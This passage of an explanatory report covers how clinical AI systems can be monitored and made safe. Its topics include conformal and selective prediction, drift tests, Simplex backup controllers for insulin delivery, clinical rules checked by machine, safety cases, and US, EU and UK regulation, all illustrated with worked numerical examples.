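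When only the mix of patients has changed, reweighting past cases can restore the guarantee. Angelopoulos and Bates imagine a hospital that set its threshold on MRI scans from equal numbers of infants and adults, although infants make up only 5% of its patients. Each infant scan should then get a weight of 0.1 and each adult scan a weight of 1.9. With these weights, 1,000 past cases provide only about as much information as 550 equally weighted ones.

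Reweighting works only if the new mix is known and the same findings still point to the same diagnosis. In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested changes to the mix and to the link between inputs and correct answers, using software that sorts requests to a digital assistant. The software was supposed to answer only when it could be right at least 90% of the time. When they raised the share of requests outside its scope to 30%, its accuracy fell to 75%. Exact reweighting brought accuracy back to 93.5%, but the software then answered fewer than half of the requests. When they changed the link between requests and correct answers, reweighting could not help. New labelled cases restored the accuracy after a small change by roughly halving the share of requests answered. After a change twice as large, the recalibrated software answered no requests.

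For gradual drift, a hospital can set the threshold from recent cases only, such as the last 500. The guarantee then weakens as the difference between those cases and the new one grows. If the probability of any event differs by at most 2 percentage points between each recent case and the new one, a 90% target still ensures about 86%. Nobody can measure that difference directly, so the hospital has to guess how fast the drift is when it chooses how many cases to use.

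Adaptive conformal prediction adjusts the threshold as results arrive. In a common version, the system starts with a tolerated error of 10%. After each miss it lowers the tolerated error by 0.9 percentage points, which lengthens the next list, and after each correct list it raises it by 0.1 points. These adjustments balance only if one list in ten is a miss, so over time the miss rate approaches 10% however the patient population changes.

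That guarantee doesn't require exchangeability, but it is much weaker. With these step sizes, it keeps the miss rate within about 9 percentage points of the target after 1,000 cases and within 0.9 points after 10,000. It applies to the long-run average, not to any particular patient or month. A system could satisfy it by listing every diagnosis for nine of every ten patients and none for the tenth. The method also needs the correct answer soon after each case, which Kopanitsa's outpatient model did not receive.

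### A certified error rate for accepted cases

In selective prediction, a model answers only when its confidence passes a threshold and otherwise abstains. A hospital can then certify a limit on the error rate among the accepted answers, which the rule about single diagnoses did not provide.

Suppose doctors check 300 randomly chosen accepted cases and find no errors. If the true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 4.9% for an error rate of 1% and smaller for higher rates. The hospital can therefore state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%.

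The hospital must fix the threshold before it looks at the 300 cases. If it tries 20 thresholds and keeps the one that happened to produce no errors, the calculation is no longer valid. Angelopoulos and Bates describe a valid way to search, which starts at the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step, and stops the first time the upper limit on the error is not below the target.

Real models make some errors, which raises the number of cases needed. With one error, certifying a rate below 1% takes 473 accepted cases. Priye and colleagues calculated how many cases are needed for an 80% chance of certifying an error rate of at most 10%, with 95% confidence that all the certificates are correct.

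| Groups with their own certificate | True error rate | Accepted cases needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 179 |
| 50 | 5% | 450 |
| 50 | 9% | 13,407 |

Certifying 50 groups whose true error is 9% would take about 670,000 checked cases, so a model that only just meets the target is almost impossible to certify group by group. Developers can merge small groups to get enough cases, but Priye and colleagues warn against merging groups that the law or fairness requires keeping separate.

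A system can also meet any error limit by accepting hardly any cases. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) addresses this with one certificate that limits the error among accepted cases and sets a minimum share of cases that the system must accept.

Sometimes the model has too few right answers to select from. If it is right on 5% of cases and answers 10%, at most half of its answers can be right, even with perfect selection. *One Score, Two Decisions* (Jiang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with records of patients with genetic diseases. Eight small language models that a hospital could run itself were each right on at most 4.6% of ultra-rare cases, so no confidence score could make half of their answers right if they answered a tenth of the cases.

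Exomiser, a tool that compares a patient's findings with known disease profiles, was right on 13.3% of the ultra-rare cases. When Jiang and colleagues accepted only the 10% of cases with the widest gap between the scores of Exomiser's top two candidates, accuracy rose to 29.0%. Selecting cases by the top candidate's score alone did not reliably improve accuracy. Because about seven in ten of the accepted answers were still wrong, they are far too unreliable to act on, though they may help a geneticist decide what to test.

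### Learning when to defer to a clinician

A clinician can be right where the model is wrong, so handing over a case can raise accuracy beyond that ceiling. The simplest rule for handing over cases is an uncertainty threshold, as in the apixaban example. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* notes that such thresholds generally carry no formal guarantee. They also do not account for how well the clinician would do.

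Learned deferral decides which cases to send to a clinician by comparing the past accuracy of the AI and of clinicians on similar cases. Suppose that on past scans with a middling AI score, the AI was right 70% of the time and radiologists 85%, so those scans should go to a radiologist. If on another kind of scan the AI was right 60% of the time and radiologists 58%, sending the scan to a radiologist gains nothing, even though the AI is less certain there. Those scans need a different test. CoDoC, a system that Google DeepMind and its partners described in 2023, learns such a rule from past AI scores, clinicians' decisions and confirmed outcomes. It does not need access to the AI model's internals.

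Like any other threshold, a learned rule is only an estimate until someone tests it on new cases. It can also become outdated in more ways than a rule based only on the model. Radiologists may tire as referred scans increase, or a new team may have different strengths. If radiologists start seeing the AI's answer before they decide, their past accuracy no longer describes their current performance.

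### Three billion cases without an error

The calculation for 300 cases works for any failure rate. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below a given value, the number of error-free cases needed is roughly 3 divided by that value.

| Failure rate to rule out | Error-free cases needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 |
| 1 in a billion | About 3 billion |

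The last row comes from aviation, where a safety-critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion operating hours. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) contrast this limit with AI rules that set no numerical limit. If hospitals checked a million cases a year, they would need about 3,000 years, or 3 billion cases, to certify a rate of at most one failure per billion cases. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion cases.

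Checking cases can show that ordinary errors are uncommon, but it cannot show that a rare disaster is nearly impossible. Suppose a dosing system gives a fatal overdose once in 10,000 decisions. It would have about a 97% chance of completing a 300-case test without a fatal overdose, yet in use it would kill about ten patients in every 100,000 decisions. Evidence that such harm is very unlikely has to come mainly from the system's design, such as a pump that physically cannot deliver more than a set amount.

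Combining safeguards reduces the testing needed only if their failures are unrelated, which was not true of the brain-haemorrhage detector and the five models that checked it. If failures are unrelated, two safeguards that each fail once in about 32,000 cases would fail together about once in a billion cases, and certifying each would take about 95,000 error-free cases. But if the second safeguard also fails in one of every 100 cases where the first fails, they fail together about once in 3 million cases.

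### Tests for drift

Since these guarantees lapse when patients or practices change, a hospital also needs to detect such changes. A drift test compares recent data with earlier data and signals if the difference is too large to be chance. Its designers set the false-alarm rate, which is how often the test signals when nothing has changed, and the miss rate, which is how often it fails to signal after a change of a given size.

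Dolin and colleagues distinguish whether the data have changed at all from whether the model's performance has fallen by more than a margin the hospital chose in advance. They recommend assessing performance once the data have changed, then finding the patients most affected so that doctors can check more of those cases.

A permutation test can check whether the data have changed. It measures the difference between last year's patients and this month's, for example in age and blood results. It then pools the two groups, splits them at random and measures the difference again, perhaps 1,000 times. If the real difference is larger than 95% of the random ones, the test raises an alarm. When nothing has changed, the two groups are exchangeable and the real split is no more likely than a random one to produce a large difference, so false alarms occur about 5% of the time.

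Testing a detector's performance requires confirmed diagnoses, and detecting a small decline requires many of them. Suppose a detector should find 90% of bleeds. A hospital needs about 250 confirmed bleeds to detect a fall to 85%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of missing the fall. If 5% of patients have a bleed, that means about 5,000 scans. Detecting a fall to 89% would take about 5,700 bleeds, or 115,000 scans. In experiments with the digital assistant, Priye and colleagues found that monitoring detected a small change in the link between requests and answers only 11.3% of the time within 2,000 checks.

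### Why weekly checks need a different test

A false-alarm rate of 5% applies to a single run of a test. A hospital that runs the test on new data every week has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in a year (1 − 0.95⁵²). If the hospital instead retests the accumulated data each week, the results are less independent, but the chance of a false alarm still rises well above 5%, and a team that keeps testing will eventually get one.

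One solution is to divide the 5% false-alarm risk among the planned weekly checks, which leaves about 0.1% for each and makes real changes harder to detect. Sequential tests don't require a fixed number of checks. Suppose a model normally errs on 5% of cases and the hospital wants to know if this has risen to 10%. The test starts with a total of 1. Each error multiplies the total by 2 (10% ÷ 5%), and each correct answer multiplies it by 0.947 (90% ÷ 95%). If the error rate is still 5%, the expected total stays at 1, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The hospital can therefore check after every case for as long as it likes and raise an alarm if the total reaches 20, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm.

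If the error rate is 10% from the start, the total reaches 20 after about 145 cases on average. A later change takes longer to detect, because the total shrinks while the model works normally. If the error rate rises to 10% after 500 normal cases, the test would typically need about 550 more cases to detect the change. Hospitals can use a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart instead, which does not let the total fall below its starting point. It reacts faster to late changes, but it will eventually raise a false alarm, so its designers control the average time between false alarms.

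Sequential methods can also keep a certificate up to date. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) derives an upper limit on the error among accepted cases that stays valid however often someone checks it. Monitoring many hospitals, patient groups and measurements at once raises the chance of false alarms, as repeated checks do. Dolin and colleagues suggest methods that control the expected share of alarms that are false.

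### Should hospitals use these tests as standard?

Dolin and colleagues argue that deployed models should be monitored with statistical tests that have stated error rates, because clinicians now check models by hand, at irregular intervals and often only after a problem has appeared. Such a test gives the same answer whoever runs it, and a regulator can examine it. They prefer these tests to continuous learning, which needs a steady supply of correct answers and makes it hard to establish which version of the model caused an error. They also prefer them to monitoring the length of conformal lists, which tends to give a warning only after performance has declined and doesn't identify the patients affected.

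They criticise conformal prediction for relying on exchangeability, but their own tests make a similar assumption, that cases within each period are independent and come from the same distribution. They acknowledge this limitation. If one patient contributes 20 scans to this month's data, a test that treats the scans as separate patients will raise too many false alarms. A hospital can reduce this problem by keeping each patient's scans together when it shuffles the data, but an outbreak that links many patients is harder to deal with.

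Chakraborty (2026), in *Beyond P-Values*, objects to relying on statistical significance when a system is released. In a simulated year, a model's ability to rank patients stayed at about 0.83, while its average calibration error rose from 0.02 to 0.12 and the average harm in the worst 5% of cases more than tripled. This is a toy example, and it is a stronger argument against a single test before release than against repeated testing. A hospital could apply Dolin and colleagues' performance test to calibration. Severe harm is harder to test because the worst 5% of 250 cases is only about 12 patients.

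A statistically sound signal can also be clinically trivial. The test for changed data checks whether two periods are exactly alike, which they never are, so a large enough hospital will almost always get a signal. The performance test avoids this by allowing a margin. That makes it the better trigger for pausing a model, while a change in the data is a reason to check more diagnoses. Dolin and colleagues present their proposal in a position paper, without a hospital trial, and restrict it to predictive models, so their tests do not yet cover systems that write free text, such as those that advise patients.

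## Verified backup controllers and clinical rules checked by machine

One way to guard against a rare disaster such as a fatal overdose is to let an AI controller choose the doses but switch to a simpler controller while that controller can still keep the patient safe. Engineers then try to prove that the patient stays safe whatever the AI proposes.

### A backup that takes over early enough

The Simplex architecture has three parts. The primary controller, which may be a neural network, performs well but is unverified. The backup controller is simple enough for engineers to prove how it will behave. A decision module checks each action the primary controller proposes and either allows it or switches to the backup.

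The module has to switch while the backup can still succeed. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car has not crashed yet, but braking can no longer prevent the crash. The recoverable region is the set of states from which the backup can still keep the system safe. If *s* is the current state, *a* the proposed action and *f*(*s*, *a*) the state that would follow, the module switches when

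*f*(*s*, *a*) lies outside the recoverable region.

A marketed insulin pump enters fallback mode after it detects a fault, whereas a Simplex system can switch to its backup controller even when every component works, if the proposed dose is dangerous.

The safety argument has four premises:

1. The system starts inside the recoverable region.
2. The region contains no unsafe state.
3. From any state in the region, the backup's next action leads to another state in the region.
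4. The decision module knows the current state, predicts the next one correctly, and switches before a bad action takes effect.

If all four hold, every step ends inside the region, because either the module has confirmed that the primary controller's action stays inside or the backup acts and stays inside. The system therefore never reaches an unsafe state. This guarantee holds for any primary controller, so developers can retrain or replace the controller without repeating the proof.

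The approach has worked in aviation. Hobbs and colleagues describe an F-16 whose student pilot lost consciousness in May 2016 and went into a steep dive. An automatic system levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the primary controller, and the backup was a single fixed manoeuvre. But engineers can predict an F-16's response to its controls far better than anyone can predict a patient's response to insulin.

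### A recoverable region for insulin

The patient in the insulin pump example needs 0.8 units an hour to keep glucose steady, and each extra unit lowers it by 50 mg/dL. Suppose the body uses up half of the remaining active insulin every hour. The backup controller turns the pump off, and any glucose below 70 mg/dL counts as unsafe.

With four units active, the body uses two in the first hour, which is 1.2 more than it needs, so glucose falls by 60 mg/dL. It uses one unit in the second hour, and glucose falls by another 10. After that, glucose rises.

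| Active insulin | Further fall with the pump off | Lowest recoverable glucose |
|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 10 mg/dL | 80 mg/dL |
| 3 units | 35 mg/dL | 105 mg/dL |
| 4 units | 70 mg/dL | 140 mg/dL |

At 120 mg/dL with three units of insulin active, the patient is inside the safe region. If the primary controller proposes one more unit, the decision module blocks the dose and turns the pump off, because four active units require a glucose of at least 140 mg/dL. A rule that checked only the current reading would allow the dose, because 120 is normal.

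### The artificial pancreas in the Neural Simplex study

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) ran an early test of this idea on insulin in *Neural Simplex Architecture*. The primary controller was a neural network that set the insulin rate between meals, and the backup turned the pump off. They wanted glucose to stay between 4 and 11 mmol/L (about 72 to 198 mg/dL), but counted only values below 4 as unsafe. High glucose lowered the network's score in training but never triggered the backup.

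The decision module tested a proposed dose by simulating the patient for one step with that dose and then with the pump off until glucose began to rise. Glucose at that turning point is the lowest the patient would reach. If it was below 4 mmol/L, the module switched to the backup.

In the original Simplex design, a person had to turn the primary controller back on after a switch to the backup. Phan and colleagues automated this step. The module simulated the neural network for the next ten steps and returned control if none of the network's doses would trigger another switch. Returning control too early would not invalidate the safety argument, since the module keeps checking every dose, but it could make control alternate rapidly between the two controllers. While the backup was in charge, the network also retrained on the simulated results of the doses it would have given.

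The researchers deliberately left the network poorly trained. In 10,000 simulated runs, the backup took over in 250 of the first 400 and in none of the rest. They then tested the original and retrained networks without the backup, using the same 1,000 starting states for both. The original network proposed an unrecoverable dose in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained one in none.

Retraining also raised the network's average performance score from 824 to 2,402, mostly because its runs lasted longer. A run stopped at the first unrecoverable dose, so the original network's runs averaged 217 steps, while the retrained network's lasted the full 500. Per step, the score rose only from about 3.8 to 4.8. The study also shows that retraining can repair a network that the researchers had left weak, but it would be more useful to know how often the backup would interrupt a good one.

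### The premises in a real patient

The simulation used an approximate model of the body with three quantities: glucose, insulin in the blood and insulin under the skin. The decision module had exact values for all three. A real pump receives only a glucose reading and must estimate the insulin from past doses. That estimate may be wrong if a tube has leaked or the user has injected insulin by hand.

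Even with perfect records, the same dose affects different people differently, and its effect on one person varies from day to day. Suppose exercise makes the example patient more sensitive to insulin, so that each unit lowers glucose by 75 mg/dL instead of 50, while glucose still rises by 40 mg/dL an hour without insulin. With three units active and the pump off, glucose would fall by about 89 mg/dL instead of 35. The decision module would still treat 120 mg/dL as recoverable, but the patient's glucose would drop to about 31 mg/dL.

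**The sensor reading lags behind actual glucose.** If glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute and the reading is ten minutes behind, actual glucose is 100 when the display shows 120. With three units of insulin active, the ordinary example patient is already outside the recoverable region, so turning off the pump would come too late.

A car's backup controller can brake harder, but an insulin pump's strongest response is to stop, because it cannot remove insulin it has already delivered. Each dose therefore shrinks the set of states from which the backup can succeed, so the safety module has to judge a dose correctly before the pump delivers it. A backup that could also raise glucose, for example by telling the patient to eat sugar, would enlarge that set, but only if the patient is awake.

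**Stopping the pump counts as safe only if high glucose isn't classed as unsafe.** In the example, glucose eventually rises by 40 mg/dL an hour for as long as the pump stays off. If values above 180 mg/dL also counted as unsafe, no state would be recoverable and the proof would cover no states. This is a serious gap in the 2019 definition, because long periods without insulin can cause ketoacidosis.

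*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) describes a version of the Simplex architecture that could allow a better backup controller, because the backup doesn't have to be verified in advance. Instead, the backup generates a sequence of actions, and the decision module stores this plan only if a simulation shows that it stays safe indefinitely. If the next plan fails the check or arrives late, the system follows the last stored plan.

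A plan for an insulin pump might stop insulin for 75 minutes and then deliver 0.8 units an hour. This could keep glucose in range, but only if 0.8 is the right rate. The proof would therefore depend on the same kind of preset rate that Gasca Garcia and colleagues found was often wrong. The method also needs an accurate model of the system, as Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge.

Designers can add a safety margin to allow for these errors. To protect the more sensitive patient, the module would have to require glucose of at least 159 mg/dL when three units are active, but an ordinary patient at 130 would then lose insulin unnecessarily. Users may also lose patience with unnecessary interventions. During development of the F-16 system, one pilot expected that a single false pull-up would make pilots turn it off.

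### Later tests in simulated patients and people

In *Glycemic Safety Tube*, Singh, Basu and colleagues (2026) try to prove a single controller safe for a range of patients, without a backup. Their proof shows that glucose stays between 70 and 180 mg/dL if meals and the patient's characteristics stay within stated limits and the body clears insulin fast enough. The last condition is needed because the pump cannot remove insulin. In 300 three-day simulations on a three-equation model of the body, glucose never left that range.

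The researchers then ran the controller on a more detailed simulator with 13 variables and six virtual patients. With three meals a day, glucose was in range 93.4% of the time and above 180 for the rest, and it never fell below 70. This is a good result by clinical standards, but it falls short of the 100% guaranteed by the proof. The guarantee failed when the simulated body changed, and a real body differs from both simulations.

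A controller can also fail on patients it was not trained on. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight kinds of controller to recommend insulin doses and meals, using one virtual patient per age group and diabetes type. Seven of the eight kept glucose in range 83% to 89% of the time in the training patients, but only 74% to 78% in new patients. The eighth did badly in both groups.

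Kwon and colleagues added a "shield" that forecasts glucose for two hours after each possible recommendation. If the forecast drops below 80 mg/dL, the shield makes that recommendation less likely. This threshold is 10 mg/dL above the clinical limit of 70, so if the forecast is no more than 10 mg/dL too high in 95% of cases, a recommendation that passes the check keeps glucose at 70 or above with at least 95% probability over those two hours. The guarantee does not cover recommendations that fail the check, which the system can still make.

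In virtual patients with type 1 diabetes, the predictive shield added 3 to 8 percentage points of time in range for six of the controllers and gave no useful improvement for the other two. A simpler shield with fixed rules often made things worse. It corrected high glucose with large insulin doses, then treated the resulting lows with food, so glucose swung up and down. The predictive shield also has a gap, because it stops checking forecasts when glucose is between 60 and 80, where small errors caused repeated unnecessary corrections. Below 60, it recommends sugar and blocks insulin.

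Some newer designs check less than their names suggest. *A Hybrid Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control Algorithm with a Safety Limiter* simulates only 30 minutes ahead, but in the worked example with four units of insulin active, glucose reaches its lowest point after two hours. The safety layer in *Tail-Risk-Aware Model Predictive Control for Hypoglycemia Mitigation in Automated Insulin Delivery* limits each dose and how fast doses can change. The paper states that these limits do not guarantee safe glucose. Dose limits are much easier to verify because they require no model of the patient, but a series of permitted doses can still add up to too much insulin.

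Neural-network insulin control has been tested in people. In a pilot crossover study cited by *Artificial Pancreas and Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery*, a neural network kept glucose in range 86.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for an established algorithm. Glucose was below 70 mg/dL 1.9% of the time with the network and 1.8% with the algorithm. These results support using the network as a primary controller, but the study did not test a verified backup.

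Researchers still use Simplex. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) compares a Simplex-based filter with other methods on simulated glucose control. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose it as the runtime layer for vehicles and drones that use large AI models, because such models are very difficult to verify directly. Medical research has been slower to adopt these methods. According to *Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics*, fewer than 3% of applied studies of surgical robots that learn by trial and error include a formal safety guarantee or a runtime shield.

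### A ward rule as a formula

A recoverable region requires a model of how the patient will respond. A monitor can avoid part of this requirement by checking whether care follows a written rule. Hospitals already have many such rules in clinical pathways, which are plans for what care a patient should receive and when. *Clinical Pathways as Safety Specifications for Physical AI in Hospital Wards* (Franchini, Mallardi and colleagues, 2026) proposes translating these rules into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measurements over time.

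Their example is a patient with high blood pressure who takes pills at 07:00 and 21:00. Each pill should lower the pressure within one to three hours. A simplified version of that rule is "after every pill, systolic pressure must reach 140 mmHg or less at some point between one and three hours later". (Systolic pressure is the higher of the two numbers in a reading.) As a formula, this is

□ (pill → ◇[1 h, 3 h] (pressure ≤ 140)).

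The square means "always", the arrow means "if this happens, then", and the diamond means "at least once within this time window".

The logic can also measure how far a patient is from breaking the rule. For a single reading, the score is 140 minus the pressure, so a positive score means the reading meets the target. "At least once" takes the best score in the window, and "always" takes the worst score across all pills. Suppose the patient takes the morning pill at 07:00 and staff record three readings.

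| Time | Systolic pressure | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 08:15 | 156 mmHg | −16 |
| 08:55 | 152 mmHg | −12 |
| 09:45 | 146 mmHg | −6 |

The best score is −6, so the patient missed the target by 6 mmHg. A last reading of 137 would have raised the score to +3 and satisfied the rule. If the evening pill scores +4, the score for the whole day is still −6.

The monitor can't determine at 08:55 that the pill has failed, because the window stays open until 10:00. Franchini and colleagues also include a rule that every scheduled reading must lie between 110 and 140. Under that rule, a reading of 152 scores −12 and raises an alert immediately. A hospital using both rules would therefore alert staff about high pressure while the pill still had an hour to work. Clinicians would have to judge whether that alert is useful, because the formula can't determine it.

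The rule also needs readings at the right times. If nobody measures the pressure between 08:00 and 10:00, the monitor has nothing to score and should report the result as unknown. The pathway's five daily readings would have to include at least one in each window.

Franchini and colleagues designed the monitor for a robot that visits patients, checks that the right person is present and starts each measurement. The robot can evaluate the rules but not change them. Each alert names the broken rule and gives a severity score and a separate confidence score. The confidence score relies on conformal prediction, which assumes exchangeability, and the researchers acknowledge that this assumption often fails around clinical events.

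The paper illustrates the design with a constructed one-day trace. A high reading scores −12, a blood-pressure measurement cut short by a device failure scores −21, and an unscheduled pill at 21:02, two minutes after the evening dose, scores −8. If the monitor ranked its alerts by these scores, as the paper suggests it could, a nurse would see the possible double dose last. Scores from different rules need a common clinical scale to be comparable.

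The paper attributes the 21:02 alert partly to the lack of a fall in pressure after the pill. But a monitor could not detect this until about midnight, when the three-hour window closes. At 21:02 it could detect a third opening of the dispenser on a day with two prescribed pills. The pill count is a better safeguard here because, if the scheduled pill lowers the pressure, the response rule would also count that fall as a response to the extra pill.

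The researchers say their trace shows feasibility, not clinical benefit, and nobody has deployed the system. Before a trial, someone would also have to translate each pathway into formulas and have clinicians check them, because a monitor will enforce a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one.

### Safety cases and the evidence from monitors

A proof or an alert log is only one piece of evidence about a system's safety. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes a safety case as starting with a main claim, such as "this pump rarely causes low glucose". Smaller claims support the main one, and tests, measurements or proofs support the smaller claims. The argument consists of the reasons why this evidence is enough.

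Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that engineers can understand a neural network well enough to rule out faults in it. They recommend guarding it with simpler components that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The safety case then needs separate arguments for the monitor, for the response it triggers, and for the whole combination. The last argument is needed because components can cause harm together even when each works as designed. In the 2015 insulin trials, the algorithm correctly suspended insulin, but delivery may have restarted at the preset rate after the radio link failed.

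A good argument that a design has no faults also reduces the testing needed. If a system has run for 1,000 hours without failure and nothing else is known about it, Bloomfield and Rushby put the chance of another 1,000 failure-free hours at about 50%. If engineers were already 95% confident that the design contained no faults, the same test would make about 10,000 further failure-free hours likely. That confidence could be reasonable for a simple backup and decision module, but would be hard to justify for the neural network they guard or for a model of the patient's body.

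Monitoring continues to supply evidence after installation. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend checking the smaller claims during use, since they may fail before the main one does. In a self-driving car, the main claim might be that it never hits a pedestrian, and a smaller one that it keeps a metre away. Repeated passes at half a metre would be a warning even if nobody had been hurt. A safety case for an insulin infusion controlled by AI in a hospital might include these claims:

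| Claim | Evidence before use | Evidence during use |
|---|---|---|
| The backup prevents glucose below 70 mg/dL if it starts in time | Proof, simulations and patient trials | Lowest glucose after each switch |
| Glucose forecasts are accurate enough to decide when to switch | Tests on past patients | Gap between forecast and later reading |
| The sensor is close to the true blood glucose | Clinical tests | Comparison with blood samples |
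| A nurse can take over in time | Practice drills | Time from alarm to response |

Bloomfield and Rushby write that "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". The blood samples are essential because the forecast and the later reading both come from the sensor, so if it drifts, the two may agree while both are wrong.

Even after thirty switches without glucose falling below 70, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10%. But one low after a timely switch would show that the first claim is false for at least one patient. The hospital should then widen the margin or stop using the system until it understands why the low happened.

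### Planning the handover of an insulin infusion

The handover to a nurse needs as much planning as the switch between controllers. The University of York's healthcare guidance, *2.6 Handling change during operation*, gives managing an insulin infusion as an example of what AI might do. It warns that staff who no longer control the treatment themselves may lose track of the patient's condition and be less able to step in.

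The guidance recommends two kinds of limit: a soft limit, which the AI may cross but which signals that a handover is likely, and a hard limit, which it must never cross. For an insulin infusion, a hospital might alert the nurse when glucose falls below 100 mg/dL and require a handover before it reaches 80. The gap between the two limits has to allow for the nurse's response time, which is at most ten minutes if glucose is falling by 2 mg/dL a minute.

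The hospital must also decide what the AI does while it waits for the nurse. The York guidance lists three options: carrying on as normal, holding the output steady, or returning to the last output known to be safe. When glucose is falling, any of these could be dangerous if it keeps insulin flowing, so the plan may need to stop the infusion for a limited time. The guidance calls for a maximum length for this wait, which would prevent a short pause from becoming hours without insulin.

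Once the nurse is in control, the AI can switch off or keep running without controlling the pump. Keeping it running makes it easier to compare its proposed doses with the nurse's before it controls the pump again. The guidance calls for restart criteria and a log that lets the nurse understand the situation quickly. It also recommends practising handovers in simulations and on the ward. If a handover leads to harm or a near miss, the hospital should reconsider its safety case.

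## What US, EU and UK rules require

No rule in the United States, the European Union or the United Kingdom requires every clinical AI system to detect its own wrong answers. US manufacturers are mostly advised to provide monitoring and fallbacks. EU and UK law already requires device makers to limit the harm from a fault. The EU will add duties specific to AI in August 2028.

| | Detecting failures | Fallback | Monitoring after sale |
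|---|---|---|---|
| US | Advised, with binding rules for some device types | Advised, with binding rules for some device types | Reports of serious harm required, performance monitoring advised |
| EU now | Required for some functions, such as drug delivery | Must reduce the risk from a fault | Required |
| EU from August 2, 2028 | Staff must be able to notice anomalies | Staff must be able to stop the system, but a backup is optional | Required, with added duties for AI |
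| Great Britain | Much as in the EU now | Much as in the EU now | Required |

### Advice and duties in the United States

The FDA's main document on AI-enabled devices is a 67-page draft guidance from January 2025 that covers devices from design to daily use (Al-Faruque, 2025, *FDA issues draft guidance on developing and managing AI-enabled devices*). *From Bench to Bedside*, a legal analysis, quotes its central recommendation, that manufacturers "should have a postmarket performance monitoring plan". In FDA guidance, "should" marks a recommendation, so manufacturers are not legally required to have such a plan.

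The FDA's draft guidance on AI is not yet final, and it will be only advisory when it is. An earlier FDA agenda put it on the B-list, for documents the agency finishes if it has the resources. On October 1, 2026, the FDA made it one of its top priorities for the next 12 months (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The law requires a manufacturer to report any death or serious injury that its device may have caused, and any malfunction that could cause one if it happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but not malfunctions.

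These reporting duties fit mechanical failures, such as a broken pump, better than wrong predictions. If the FDA cleared a detector known to miss 6% of bleeds, one more missed bleed is not clearly a malfunction. If the radiologist then finds the bleed, there is no injury to report. In the Emory audit, a commercial detector found a smaller share of bleeds than it had in its clearance data. A shortfall like that could last for years without triggering a compulsory report.

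A few kinds of device must have a fallback. For example, US federal regulations require manufacturers of infusion pumps that take commands from a separate controller to keep treatment safe when the connection fails, and to test what happens during and after the interruption. These requirements go further than the FDA's voluntary guidance on closed-loop devices.

### Software outside device regulation

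In 2016 Congress excluded several kinds of software from the legal definition of a medical device. They include administrative programs, apps that encourage a healthy lifestyle and are unrelated to disease, and some tools that help clinicians make decisions. A decision tool is excluded only if it does not analyse medical images or signals and the clinician can review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software.

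The brain-haemorrhage detector is a device because it analyses images. A program that reminds a doctor of a published guideline and shows the relevant passage probably is not. Sepsis scores are harder to classify. They use ordinary hospital records, but a nurse who sees a score of 30 may have no practical way to check how the model calculated it.

The exclusion for decision tools covers only advice to health professionals, so software that advises patients about treatment doesn't qualify. But legal duties have little effect if the FDA doesn't enforce them, and it has signalled that it does not plan to intervene in Utah's prescription trial.

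When software falls outside the legal definition of a medical device, its maker has no FDA duty to report injuries, and the hospital may be the only organisation checking it. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business group, urges the FDA to keep this boundary and not apply its plans for generative AI to such software.

### Planning changes in advance

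A monitor may show that a model needs recalibration, but changing a cleared device can require a new FDA application. In a predetermined change control plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test them and what risks they carry. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application.

The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans in December 2024 (RAPS, 2024) and issued a further final version in August 2025. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) summarises the August version, which explains what a plan must contain and when a change still needs a new application.

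A company that expects its sepsis model's risk estimates to drift could commit in its plan to recalibrating the model on the latest 10,000 patients if the calibration slope falls below 0.85. It would then test the new version on 5,000 other patients and release it only if it catches at least as many cases as the old one with no more false alarms. The company could also commit to restoring the old version if the new one performs worse in use.

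Such a plan makes monitoring more useful because the company can act on a signal within weeks. But the plans are voluntary, and a manufacturer does not need one to sell a model that never changes. The 2022 law that authorizes them lets the FDA require that a plan include notification if the device does not work as intended, which is one way the agency can make its advice binding for a particular product.

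### The FDA's search for a way to measure performance

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure AI devices' performance in real use, including which signals should prompt a response. The request created no duties. In August 2026 the agency published a discussion paper on generative AI devices and also asked for views on monitoring after sale, according to its announcement (FDA, 2026). RAPS's *GenAI* reports that more than 500 comments gave competing advice.

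The discussion paper proposes judging a device by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. A program that drafts a leaflet for a nurse to edit would score low on both, while one that orders drugs by itself would score high. The Chamber of Commerce supports this approach, which could lead to stricter monitoring of devices that score high.

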